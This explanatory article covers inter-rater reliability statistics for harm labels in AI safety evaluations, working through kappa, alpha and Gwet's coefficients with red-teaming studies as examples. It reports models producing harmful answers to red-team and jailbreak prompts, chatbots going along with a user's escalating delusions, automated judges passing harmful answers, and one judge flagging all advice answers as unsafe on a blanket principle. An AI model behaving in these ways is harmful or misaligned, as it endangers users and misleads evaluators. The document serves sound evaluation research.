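# Why inter-rater reliability of harm labels varies with the model being rated

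## How are a model's answers rated for harm, and how is agreement scored?

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent raters, following the same instructions, produce labels that other raters would reproduce and that distinguish the rated items from one another. Psychologists and communication researchers developed most of the statistics for it between the 1950s and the 1970s, for tasks such as sorting patients by diagnosis or newspaper articles by tone. Researchers who test the safety of AI models now use the same statistics. A person, or an AI model standing in for a person (an automated judge), has to judge how harmful an answer is, and two judges may differ. Safety studies therefore often report both how often the model's answers were harmful and how well the raters agreed. Agreement can change sharply when researchers keep the same raters, prompts and scale and change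 only the rated model, the system whose answers the raters judge.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) describes a typical evaluation. Twenty-six red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out illegal, unethical or misleading content. Half the prompts used only text, and the other half made the same attacks with text and images combined. The researchers sent every prompt to four commercial models, all since superseded: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. They kept all 2,904 answers, whether the model had complied, partly complied or refused.

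Seventeen trained raters then gave each answer a harm label from 1 to 5: not at all, mildly, moderately, very or extremely harmful. They did not know which model had written an answer or whether its prompt had contained an image, and no one rated answers to their own prompts. Raters gave refusals a 1, like any other harmless answer, and ticked a separate flag if the model had declined to engage at all, which the study calls a default refusal. They produced 47,408 ratings, or about sixteen per answer.

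The researchers used these ratings to compute an attack success rate for each model: about 62 per cent for Pixtral 12B, 39 per cent for Qwen VL Plus, 19 per cent for GPT-4o and 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Their appendix describes the rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but the figures match the share of individual ratings above 1. Readers can check this against the rating totals for the same four models in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026). A later study with the same prompts, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), explicitly counts any rating above 1 as a successful attack. A rating of "mildly harmful" therefore adds as much to the rate as one of "extremely harmful", and the rate depends most on where each rater draws the line between 1 and 2.

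Van Doren and Ford reported the attack success rates and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799 over all the answers. They took the alpha as a sign of high reliability.

### Agreement is not yet reliability

Agreement is how close the raters' labels are to one another, while reliability is how well those labels distinguish between answers, given the errors that raters make. If two raters label every answer "harmless" without reading any, they agree perfectly, but their labels don't show which answers are more harmful.

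*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) separates three things that people call reliability. Stability means that a rater repeats their own labels on a second pass, reproducibility means that different people with the same instructions arrive at the same labels, and accuracy means that the labels match a known standard. Harm studies nearly always test reproducibility, because they have no answer key. No agreement coefficient can detect an error that all the raters share. If all seventeen raters fail to recognize the same dangerous chemical details, for example, they will agree on the wrong labels.

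The simplest statistic is observed agreement, the share of rater pairs that give an answer the same label. With two raters, this is the share of answers on which they match. Nine raters make 36 pairs, so if eight call an answer harmless and one calls it harmful, 28 pairs match and observed agreement on that answer is 78 per cent.

Observed agreement is hard to read on its own because some of it would arise even if raters paid no attention to the answers. Two people who label at random match about half the time when two labels are equally common, and only a fifth of the time when five are. Most coefficients therefore take the form

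$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_o$ is observed agreement and $A_e$ is chance agreement, the agreement to expect if raters assigned labels without regard to the answer. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance and the denominator is the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. The coefficients differ in how they work out $A_e$.

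### Kappa and alpha by hand

Take 100 answers and two raters, A and B, who label each one harmful or harmless. Each calls half of the answers harmful.

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A: harmless | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They match on 90 answers, so $A_o = 0.90$. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, gets chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies:

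$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_c p_{A}(c)\,p_{B}(c)$$

Here $p_A(c)$ is the share of answers that rater A labels $c$. Each rater labels half the answers "harmful", so by chance they would both choose "harmful" on $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ of the answers and both choose "harmless" on another 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.80$.

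Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$, the observed disagreement, is the average distance between two labels on the same answer. $D_e$, the expected disagreement, is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from all the labels, regardless of which answers they came from. For yes/no labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not.

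In the table, 10 answers out of 100 have mismatched labels, so $D_o = 0.10$. The pooled data contain 200 labels, 100 of each kind. For any one label, 100 of the remaining 199 are of the opposite kind, so $D_e = 100/199 = 0.5025$. Alpha is $1 - 0.10/0.5025 = 0.801$. This is slightly higher than kappa because a label cannot be paired with itself, which leaves 199 possible partners instead of 200. The difference shrinks as the sample grows.

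The labels in this example were chosen to split evenly, so chance agreement is one half and 90 per cent agreement gives a coefficient of 0.80. When raters almost always or almost never give a label, chance agreement rises toward observed agreement and the coefficient falls sharply, as *DistressBench* (2026) notes of clinicians' ratings of crisis support. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers sort ten items into 0 and 1 and agree on six of them. Fourteen of their twenty labels are 0, so two labels drawn at random would match 56 per cent of the time, and alpha is 0.095, barely above the value of 0 that indicates chance agreement.

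Kappa and alpha diverge when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose A and B match on 70 of 100 answers. If the 30 disagreements split evenly and each rater calls 50 answers harmful, kappa is 0.40 and alpha is 0.403. If all 30 run the same way, with A calling 35 answers harmful and B calling 65, alpha stays at 0.403 because there are still 100 labels of each kind in total. Kappa rises to 0.45 because raters with opposite leanings would match less often by chance, even though B's greater readiness to see harm is a reason to distrust the labels. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a measure of data reliability partly for this reason. Krippendorff invented alpha, so he has a stake in the comparison, but they are right about the arithmetic, which is easy to check.

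Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which makes it suitable for harm ratings. Van Doren and Ford's study has about 2,000 fewer ratings than the 49,368 it would have if all seventeen raters had scored every answer.

The same literature also uses two statistics related to alpha, Fleiss' kappa and the intraclass correlation. Fleiss' kappa is for unordered labels and extends the calculation of chance agreement from pooled labels to any fixed number of raters per answer. In large samples, it nearly equals alpha for such labels. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in numerical ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than between raters. With two raters and squared numerical distances, alpha is effectively the same measure.

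### Graded scales

On a five-point harm scale, two raters who give a 1 and a 2 disagree less than two who give a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can account for this through the choice of distance function, which sets how heavily each disagreement counts.

The nominal distance ignores order: two grades match (0) or they do not (1). The interval distance treats grades as numbers and squares the gap, so 1 against 2 costs 1 and 1 against 5 costs 16. The ordinal distance treats grades as ranks, and measures how much of the pile of ratings lies between them:

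$$\delta^2_{ck} = \left( \sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2} \right)^2$$

where $n_g$ is the number of times raters used grade $g$, and the sum runs over all grades from $c$ to $k$. Weighted versions of kappa rest on the same idea, often with squared gaps.

Alpha depends heavily on the choice of distance, so an alpha reported without its distance is hard to compare with others. For one small set of ratings, Krippendorff gets 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. Hayes and Krippendorff have five observers grade the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha is 0.48 with the nominal distance, which treats the grades as unordered, and 0.76 with the ordinal distance, which treats them as ranks, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), alpha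 between human and model ratings ranges from 0.35 to 0.42 with nominal distances and from 0.49 to 0.60 with ordinal ones.

The weights in the ordinal distance depend on how often raters used each grade, so they change with the model being rated. In the rating totals that Ford and colleagues published for the seventeen-rater panel, GPT-4o's answers received 9,571 ratings of 1, 475 of 2, 503 of 4 and 614 of 5. With those counts, a disagreement between 1 and 2 weighs about 80 times as much as one between 4 and 5. For Pixtral 12B, whose ratings were spread much more evenly over the scale, it weighs about one and a half times as much. The weights enter both $D_o$ and $D_e$, so this difference does not by itself push alpha in one direction. But it does mean that a one-step disagreement at the bottom of the scale counts differently for one model's answers than for another's, even though the raters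 read the same instructions.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers mostly use two sets of thresholds to interpret agreement scores. By Krippendorff's convention, they can rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, should draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and should discard anything lower. The other set comes from a 1977 article by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called agreement slight for a kappa up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.

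Little evidence supports either the 0.80 threshold or the Landis and Koch bands. The threshold comes from a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook about practice in content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as newspapers and broadcasts. He noted that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the reliability of the coding was below 0.8. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged computational linguists to adopt kappa from content analysis, and they adopted the threshold with it, assuming that kappa and alpha were similar enough to share one rule. Nobody chose the threshold with harm rates in mind. Landis and Koch based their bands on their own opinion and offered no evidence for them.

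The two conventions also conflict. Landis and Koch would call an alpha of 0.53 "moderate", while Krippendorff would consider it unusable. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early study of the kind described above, the person who wrote each attack and three reviewers rated its success on a five-point scale. Fleiss' kappa was 0.32, which the researchers called low, although it counts as "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted coefficients such as alpha may suit many labelling tasks better than plain kappa, but concede that their values are even harder to interpret.

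A coefficient is also an estimate from a sample. For the newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the pairs of judgments 10,000 times and got a 95 per cent interval from 0.71 to 0.81 around their alpha of 0.76. The true value had about a 1 per cent chance of being below 0.70 and about a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.80. Whether the data are reliable enough therefore depends on the minimum alpha required, which Hayes and Krippendorff say depends on the research problem.

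### The same raters, a different model

Measured agreement depends on who the raters are, what they are asked, and what material they are given. *Rating the Raters* (2026) gave the same comments to a human panel and to nine AI models. Alpha for whether a comment was hate speech was 0.662 among the people and 0.861 among the models. Among the people, alpha also ranged from 0.542 to 0.810 depending on which property of the comments they were rating.

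In Van Doren and Ford's evaluation, the same seventeen people used the same five-point scale to rate four models' answers to the same 726 prompts, without knowing which model they were reading. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.818 on GPT-4o's answers and 0.534 on Claude Sonnet 3.5's. By Krippendorff's convention, a researcher could rely on the GPT-4o labels but should discard the Claude labels. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also had the lowest attack success rate of the four models.

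## How much does agreement differ from one rated model to another?

In Van Doren and Ford's evaluation, alpha differed most between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a gap of 0.284. Alpha was 0.794 on Qwen VL Plus's answers and 0.689 on Pixtral 12B's, so either set of labels supports tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's convention. The type of prompt made almost no difference. Alpha was 0.804 on answers to text-only prompts and 0.792 on answers to prompts that included an image, a gap of 0.012.

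Alpha did not consistently rise or fall with harmfulness across the four models. The most harmful model, Pixtral 12B, and the least harmful, Claude Sonnet 3.5, both had lower alphas than the other two. GPT-4o and Claude had the most similar attack success rates but the largest difference in alpha.

### Eight models and three measures

Ford and colleagues repeated the exercise with a later model from each of the four developers: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. They kept the prompts and the scale but used twelve raters instead of seventeen, who added 34,848 ratings to the first panel's. For all eight models they published the percentage of exact agreement, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC2, which is meant for graded scales. AC2 has the same general form as kappa, but its formula for chance agreement gives a smaller value when one label dominates. Its counterpart for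 unordered labels is AC1.

| Rated model | Raters | Attack success rate | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 19% | 79.3% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen Omni | 12 | 34% | 67.1% | 0.912 | 0.866 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 17 | 39% | 60.4% | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Pixtral 12B | 17 | 62% | 45.7% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Pixtral Large | 12 | 55% | 46.1% | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 19% | 70.8% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
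| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 17 | 9% | 64.5% | 0.280 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 27% | 61.7% | 0.276 | 0.928 |

The attack success rates here come from a table in the study's appendix. The running text gives much lower rates for two of the older models: under 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and between 4 and 7 per cent for GPT-4o. Those figures look like regression estimates, because the statistical model that Van Doren and Ford fitted to the first set of ratings gave a probability of a harmful rating of 2.8 per cent for Claude and 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o. The table's 9 per cent for Claude is also slightly off, since the rating totals in the same appendix work out at 10.7 per cent.

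Alpha ranges from 0.276 to 0.936 across models, and neither exact agreement nor the attack success rate predicts where a model will fall. GPT-5 and Qwen VL Plus had nearly equal exact agreement but alphas of 0.276 and 0.862. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o had the same attack success rate but alphas of 0.360 and 0.936. The change of panel does not explain the spread, because alpha varied almost as much within each panel. It ranged from 0.280 to 0.936 for the seventeen original raters and from 0.276 to 0.912 for the twelve later ones.

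The models rank very differently on AC2 than on alpha. The three models with the lowest alphas are among the four with the highest AC2. Claude Sonnet 3.5 has an alpha of 0.280 but the highest AC2, 0.964 (95 per cent interval 0.960 to 0.968). AC2 also falls as the attack success rate rises, with no exceptions among the eight models. The labels on Claude's answers therefore look close to worthless judged by alpha alone, but the best in the study judged by AC2 alone.

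An evaluator also cannot reuse the alpha from a model's predecessor. Alpha changed by 0.05 to 0.08 between generations of the Qwen, Pixtral and Claude models, but it fell from 0.936 to 0.276 between generations of OpenAI's models, while their attack success rate rose only from 19 to 27 per cent.

The exact-agreement column is hard to interpret. About 89 per cent of the ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers were 1s, so at least 79 per cent of rater pairs must have chosen the same grade, however the 1s were distributed across the answers. The table gives 64.5 per cent, so Ford and colleagues must have used a stricter definition of agreement. They may have treated a default refusal as a separate grade below 1, as they did in their charts of disagreements. In that case, two raters who both saw no harm could still count as disagreeing.

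There is a further problem with the alphas. For the four older models, the two publications give different values for what appear to be the same ratings:

| Rated model | Alpha in Van Doren and Ford | Alpha in Ford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.936 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.534 | 0.280 |

The prompts, panel size and number of ratings are identical in both publications. Neither publication names the distance function behind its alpha, and the later one does not explain why the alpha values changed. The four models are in the same order both times, which is some evidence that they really differ. How much they differ is much less certain, because the gap between GPT-4o and Claude grows from 0.284 to 0.656 with no new data.

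Gwet's coefficients had already given the same ordering in an older and larger evaluation. In 2023 Meta collected about 2,000 hostile prompts and had three annotators score each answer from its Llama 2 chat models and several competitors. Scores ran from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (no violation and very helpful), and a majority vote decided whether an answer was a violation. Agreement on AC1 or AC2 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the batch, and averaged 0.92 on Llama 2's answers. It was lower for batches from models with many violations, such as Vicuna, and higher for batches from models with few, such as Llama 2, Falcon and ChatGPT. Alpha suggests the reverse for the Claude models. Some of the measured disagreement may have had nothing to do with safety, since scores of 3, 4 and 5 all meant "no violation" and differed in how good the answer was otherwise.

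### Models that fail every time

The lowest alphas so far belong to fairly safe models, but very unsafe models can have them too. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same thirty messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The messages came from an invented user who starts out stressed and short of sleep, begins to suspect his devices, then his friends and family, and finally asks the chatbot to be his ally in exposing a plot. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation at the last message, so there were 449 answers.

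Four trained psychology students rated every answer on a four-step scale. At step 1, "naive engagement", the model takes the user's claims at face value and discusses them as questions about technology. At step 4, it consistently treats them as signs of a mental health problem. The scale measures recognition rather than harm, but the researchers consider it most dangerous for a model to stay at step 1 while the user deteriorates.

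Alpha was 0.761 across all answers. For individual models, it ranged from 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to below zero for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those last four models had a median rating of 1 on all thirty days. Sterna and colleagues point out that these four are "in fact the models raters agree on most".

Each of these per-model figures comes from a single conversation of thirty answers, so small differences between models mean little. One of the four raters also gave higher marks, averaging 2.47 while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. His weighted kappa with each colleague was about 0.69, while the other three reached 0.91 to 0.95 with one another. However, he rated all fifteen models, not just some of them. The panel also agreed on the broad course of a conversation, as the raters' dates for when a model first took a clinical view were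 typically within three days of one another.

Agreement also depended on the question the raters were asked. On the same 449 answers, the same four people had an alpha of 0.617 for how much factual information about technology the model gave, 0.350 for emotional support and 0.270 for general education about mental health. The raters chose different grades much more often when alpha was low for one question than when it was low for one model, though the two may look identical in a results table.

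*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) provides an extreme case. It describes an automated system for finding prompts that a model cannot handle. The rated model was deliberately weak, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were reasoning, following instructions and using tools, so the labels record task failures, not harm. The system rewrote each starting prompt until the model failed, and three other AI models then judged the result by voting "fail" or "pass".

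The judges voted "fail" on 90 to 97 per cent of the answers. Each pair of judges agreed on 80 to 87 per cent of the answers, but their kappas were between -0.05 and -0.11. Khandelwal gives the number of prompts as 45, but the percentages fit the 30 prompts of an earlier pilot. With 30 prompts, one judge passed one answer and the other two passed three each. The published kappas then match exactly only if no two judges passed the same answer, which means that they agreed only on fails.

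### Different questions and different attacks

Agreement can differ just as much between groups of answers from one model. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) examines answers from only one system, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers asked it 300 questions that called for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire, and another 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects. Six automated judges gave each answer six yes/no labels, including whether the model had refused and whether the answer was safe.

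The researchers then used Google Translate to translate the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and had the judges label them again. Translation should not change whether an answer is a refusal, so a reliable judge would give the same label in all six languages. In this test, alpha measures how consistent a single judge's labels are across languages.

| Judge and label | Advice: same label | Advice: alpha | Violence: same label | Violence: alpha |
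|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A, refusal | 99.89% | 0.00 | 95.97% | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-27B, refusal | 99.89% | 0.00 | 98.36% | 0.96 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, refusal | 99.88% | 0.86 | 96.24% | 0.92 |

Cohere's Command-A contradicted itself in about one of every 900 comparisons on the advice questions and had an alpha of zero. On the violence questions, it contradicted itself in about one of every 25 and had an alpha of 0.91. Gemini-2.5-Flash was a hundredth of a percentage point less consistent than Command-A on the advice questions, but its alpha was 0.86. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever refused an advice question, so all of these alphas depend on a tiny number of answers.

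Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared the six judges with one another, and some of the low alphas in this comparison came with low agreement. The judges agreed on whether an advice answer was safe in 74 to 79 per cent of comparisons, depending on the language, and alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages. They agreed on violence in about 90 per cent of comparisons or more, and alpha was between 0.42 and 0.61. The disagreement about advice arose partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice answers unsafe on the principle that an AI model should not give such advice at all, and the other judges did not apply that principle.

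Human raters show the same mixture. For *CourtGuard* (2026), which proposes a way of checking answers against a written safety policy, three people labelled nine sets of answers as safe or unsafe. One set came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the other eight from jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Eight sets had 100 answers each, and the "Adaptive Attacks" set had 50. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.786 over the nine sets, but sets with more unanimous labels did not always have a higher kappa. The three people were unanimous on 92 per cent of the answers to a jailbreak called DAN, where kappa was 0.527, and on 93 per cent of the answers to one called PAIR, where it was 0.893. They were unanimous on only 80 per cent of the answers to a third, GCG, where kappa was 0.725.

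The lowest kappa in that study, 0.475, was for Puzzler, where the three raters were unanimous on only 64 per cent of the answers. DAN was the only other set with a "moderate" kappa, but the raters were unanimous on 92 per cent of its answers.

### Automated judges checked against people

Many evaluators now use an automated judge for most of the rating and test it on a sample labelled by people. The result also depends on which models' answers are in the sample. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that span several turns of conversation, gives results for five rated models and two judges, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

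| Rated model | Llama Guard: agreement with people | Llama Guard: kappa | GPT-4.1-mini: agreement with people | GPT-4.1-mini: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 77.2% | 0.145 | 13.4% | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0.124 | 14.1% | -0.002 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 77.9% | 0.526 | 88.6% | 0.738 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.2% | 0.338 | 91.3% | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 92.6% | 0.827 | 45.6% | 0.147 |

Llama Guard matched the human labels on 77 to 79 per cent of the answers from four of the five models, but its kappas on those four ranged from 0.124 to 0.526. Its kappas differed even between Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, where its agreement with the human labels was identical. With two raters and yes/no labels, kappa can differ at the same level of agreement only because the labels occur with different frequencies. This pair of results therefore counts against the description of kappa in *MultiBreak*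 as "robust to label imbalance".

As a judge, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people on 91 per cent of its own answers but on only about 14 per cent of DeepSeek-7B's and Qwen3-8B's. It seldom flagged a harmless answer, so it must have passed most of the answers that people found harmful. Here the near-zero kappas reflect a real problem with the judge. An evaluator who had tested it only on GPT-4.1-mini's or Gemini's answers would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have missed most of the harm in the other models' answers.

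Two judges can also err in opposite directions on the same model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automated evaluators with human labels on answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3, two older open models from Meta. Under GCG, which attaches an optimized string of characters to each prompt, 4.2 per cent of attacks succeeded on Llama-2 and 5.0 per cent on Llama-3 according to the human labels, a difference that is not statistically significant. Six of the eight evaluators also gave the two models success rates within one percentage point of each other.

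The remaining two evaluators did not. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite put the attack success rate at 4.4 per cent for Llama-2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama-3. The Llama-3 figure was lower because the classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on that model, 14 of which were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation filter gave 3.5 per cent for Llama-2 and 7.7 per cent for Llama-3. It flagged 34 of Llama-3's answers that the human labels did not count as successes, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Used alone, the classifier would have suggested that Llama-2 was easier to attack than Llama-3, and the filter the reverse.

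The classifier and the moderation filter still agreed with people on a high proportion of Llama-3's answers. If 26 successes make up 5.0 per cent, there were about 520 answers, and the classifier matched the human labels on roughly 97 per cent of them and the filter on roughly 90 per cent. Kappa works out at about 0.54 for the classifier and 0.13 for the filter.

### Smaller gaps

Agreement does not always differ much between models. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated how several chatbots handled conversations about suicide risk, in three sets of 30. Their chance-corrected reliability was 0.77 overall, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.71 to 0.82. They were most consistent on GPT-4o, as Van Doren and Ford's raters had been, but the intervals for all the chatbots overlapped, so the order may be due to sampling chance. Their most common disagreement,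 63 out of 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", whereas Ford and colleagues found that most of their raters' disagreements were a single step apart on the scale.

The most even results come from *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*. Two evaluators rated the quality of 120 answers to questions about complications after wisdom-tooth surgery, 30 from each of four chatbots. The intraclass correlation was 0.928 for ChatGPT, 0.930 for Gemini, 0.904 for Copilot and 0.916 for DeepSeek. These figures are for the average of the two evaluators' ratings, which is more reliable than a single evaluator's ratings, for which the equivalent values are roughly 0.82 to 0.87. With only 30 answers per chatbot, the confidence intervals are wide, reaching down to 0.717 for Copilot, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in agreement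 between chatbots. The evaluators also rated general quality, not harm, and the questions were ordinary clinical ones, not attacks.

The same two people also rated the safety of the 120 answers. They agreed on the level of clinical risk for 119 of them, with a weighted kappa of 0.979. They agreed on whether the chatbot had recognized the patient's condition for all 120, but kappa could not be calculated for that item because they had given every answer the same label.

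## Why does the score fall when nearly every answer gets the same label?

Kappa and alpha are undefined when two raters give every answer the same label. If either rater labels a few answers differently, both coefficients can be calculated, but their values depend almost entirely on those few answers.

### One disagreement in a hundred answers

Suppose two raters label 100 answers. Both call 99 of them harmless, and they split on the last one. Observed agreement is 99 per cent. Of the 200 labels, one is "harmful" and 199 are "harmless", so the observed disagreement $D_o$ is 1/100, and the chance that two labels drawn at random differ is

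$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 199}{200 \times 199} = \frac{1}{100}$$

Alpha is $1 - 0.01/0.01 = 0$, the value expected from raters who label at random. Kappa is also 0. Because there was only one "harmful" label, it had to be paired with a "harmless" one, so assigning the same labels at random would have produced the same agreement.

If we add one answer that both raters call harmful, observed agreement hardly changes, but three of the 202 labels are now "harmful", so $D_e$ rises to 0.029 and alpha to 0.66. A second such answer raises alpha to 0.80. Two answers out of 102 are therefore enough to raise agreement from no better than chance to the level at which, by Krippendorff's convention, researchers can rely on the labels.

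When harmful labels are rare, a simple approximation gives nearly the same values:

$$\alpha \approx \frac{2a}{2a + d}$$

Here $a$ is the number of answers that both raters call harmful, and $d$ is the number on which they split. The fraction is the share of "harmful" labels that the other rater matched. It leaves out the answers that both raters call harmless, so agreeing on another 900 of those only raises alpha from 0.663 to 0.666. Command-A's refusal labels on the advice questions had an alpha of zero because the few exceptions hardly ever matched.

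If the raters call every answer harmless, $D_o$ and $D_e$ are both zero, so alpha is 0/0, which is undefined. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) show in *Measuring agreement among several raters* that kappa is also undefined when every rater applies a label to every item. They suggest setting chance agreement to zero for that label, so that unanimity counts as perfect agreement. In their example, four raters judge ten subjects on three separate yes/no labels, agreeing completely on two and splitting two against two on the third. The correction raises the overall kappa from -0.333 to 0.733 without any change in the ratings. A researcher who records an undefined alpha as 1 is following the same convention, not reporting a measured value.

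### The confidence interval

A coefficient that depends on two or three answers is also a very uncertain estimate. One common way to get a confidence interval is to draw many new samples of the same size from the rated answers, with replacement, and calculate the coefficient for each. With the 101 answers that include one agreed harm and one split, about 23 per cent of the new samples will include the split answer but miss the agreed harm, and alpha will be 0 or just below. Another 23 per cent will include the agreed harm but miss the split, and alpha will be 1. About 13 per cent will miss both, and alpha will be undefined. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 0 to 1.

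Adding more harmless answers would not narrow the interval, because any given answer has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a resample, whether the set holds a hundred answers or ten thousand. AgreeStat, a website that recommends Gwet's coefficients over kappa, similarly says that with two raters, some patterns of ratings keep the standard error of a kappa-type coefficient just above 0.31 however many items the raters judge.

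This happens with real ratings too. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether a trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities, and 161 of the 171 labels were "individual". The evaluators agreed on 84 per cent of the trials (interval 75 to 94 per cent), but kappa was 0.04 (interval -1 to 1). On whether each trial was of good quality, where the labels split more evenly, agreement was only slightly higher at 87 per cent, but kappa was 0.74 (interval 0.38 to 1). The interval around the first kappa is so wide that the score gives little evidence of how reliable the evaluators were.

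### The same skill, a safer model

When nearly every answer gets the same label, kappa falls even with an unlimited sample and raters who are as accurate as before, so sampling error is only part of the problem.

Two numbers describe a rater's skill at yes/no labels. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the chance that the rater flags a truly harmful answer, and specificity, $Sp$, is the chance that the rater passes a truly harmless one. The prevalence, $p$, is the true share of harmful answers. Assume that two raters have the same sensitivity and specificity, and that once the truth about an answer is fixed, one rater's mistakes tell you nothing about the other's. Each rater then flags a share $q$ of the answers:

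$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

The first term is harm correctly caught and the second is false alarms. Both raters flag the same answer with probability $p\,Se^2 + (1-p)(1-Sp)^2$. If they flagged answers at the same rate but without regard to content, they would both flag one with probability $q^2$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $p(1-p)(Se+Sp-1)^2$, the agreement on "harmful" beyond chance. Agreement on "harmless" exceeds chance by the same amount, so the numerator of kappa is twice this quantity. Its denominator, the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance, is $2q(1-q)$. The twos cancel:

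$$\kappa = \frac{p(1-p)(Se+Sp-1)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

For raters who catch 90 per cent of harmful answers and pass 95 per cent of harmless ones, the formula gives these values:

| Truly harmful answers | Observed agreement | One rater's flags that the other shares | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.3% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 89.7% | 62% | 0.56 |
| 5% | 90.1% | 46% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 90.3% | 28% | 0.23 |
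| 1% | 90.4% | 18% | 0.13 |

Observed agreement rises slightly because these raters are better at recognizing harmless answers than harmful ones, and the safer model produces more harmless answers. But kappa drops by more than four fifths. In large samples, alpha has the same values as kappa because the two raters use the labels equally often.

The third column shows why the score drops. Out of 1,000 answers from a model that is harmful 1 per cent of the time, each rater flags nine of the ten harmful answers and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so most flags are mistakes. The raters make these mistakes independently, so they seldom flag the same harmless answer.

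Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, works through the same model with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90. Observed agreement stays at 82 per cent, while kappa falls from 0.64 when half the items are positive to 0.39 when 10 per cent are and 0.07 when 1 per cent are.

When harm is rare, false alarms lower kappa far more than missed harm does. At 1 per cent prevalence, with sensitivity held at 0.90, raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 increases kappa from 0.13 to 0.42. With no false alarms, kappa rises as harm becomes rarer, from 0.82 at 50 per cent prevalence to 0.90 at 1 per cent. A dominant label therefore makes kappa very sensitive to mistakes on the answers that should get that label, but does not lower kappa by itself.

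Kappa also falls when nearly every answer is harmful, because raters miss some of the harm. If 99 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, the raters in the table have a kappa of 0.07. This is lower than their kappa on the very safe model because they miss harm twice as often as they raise a false alarm.

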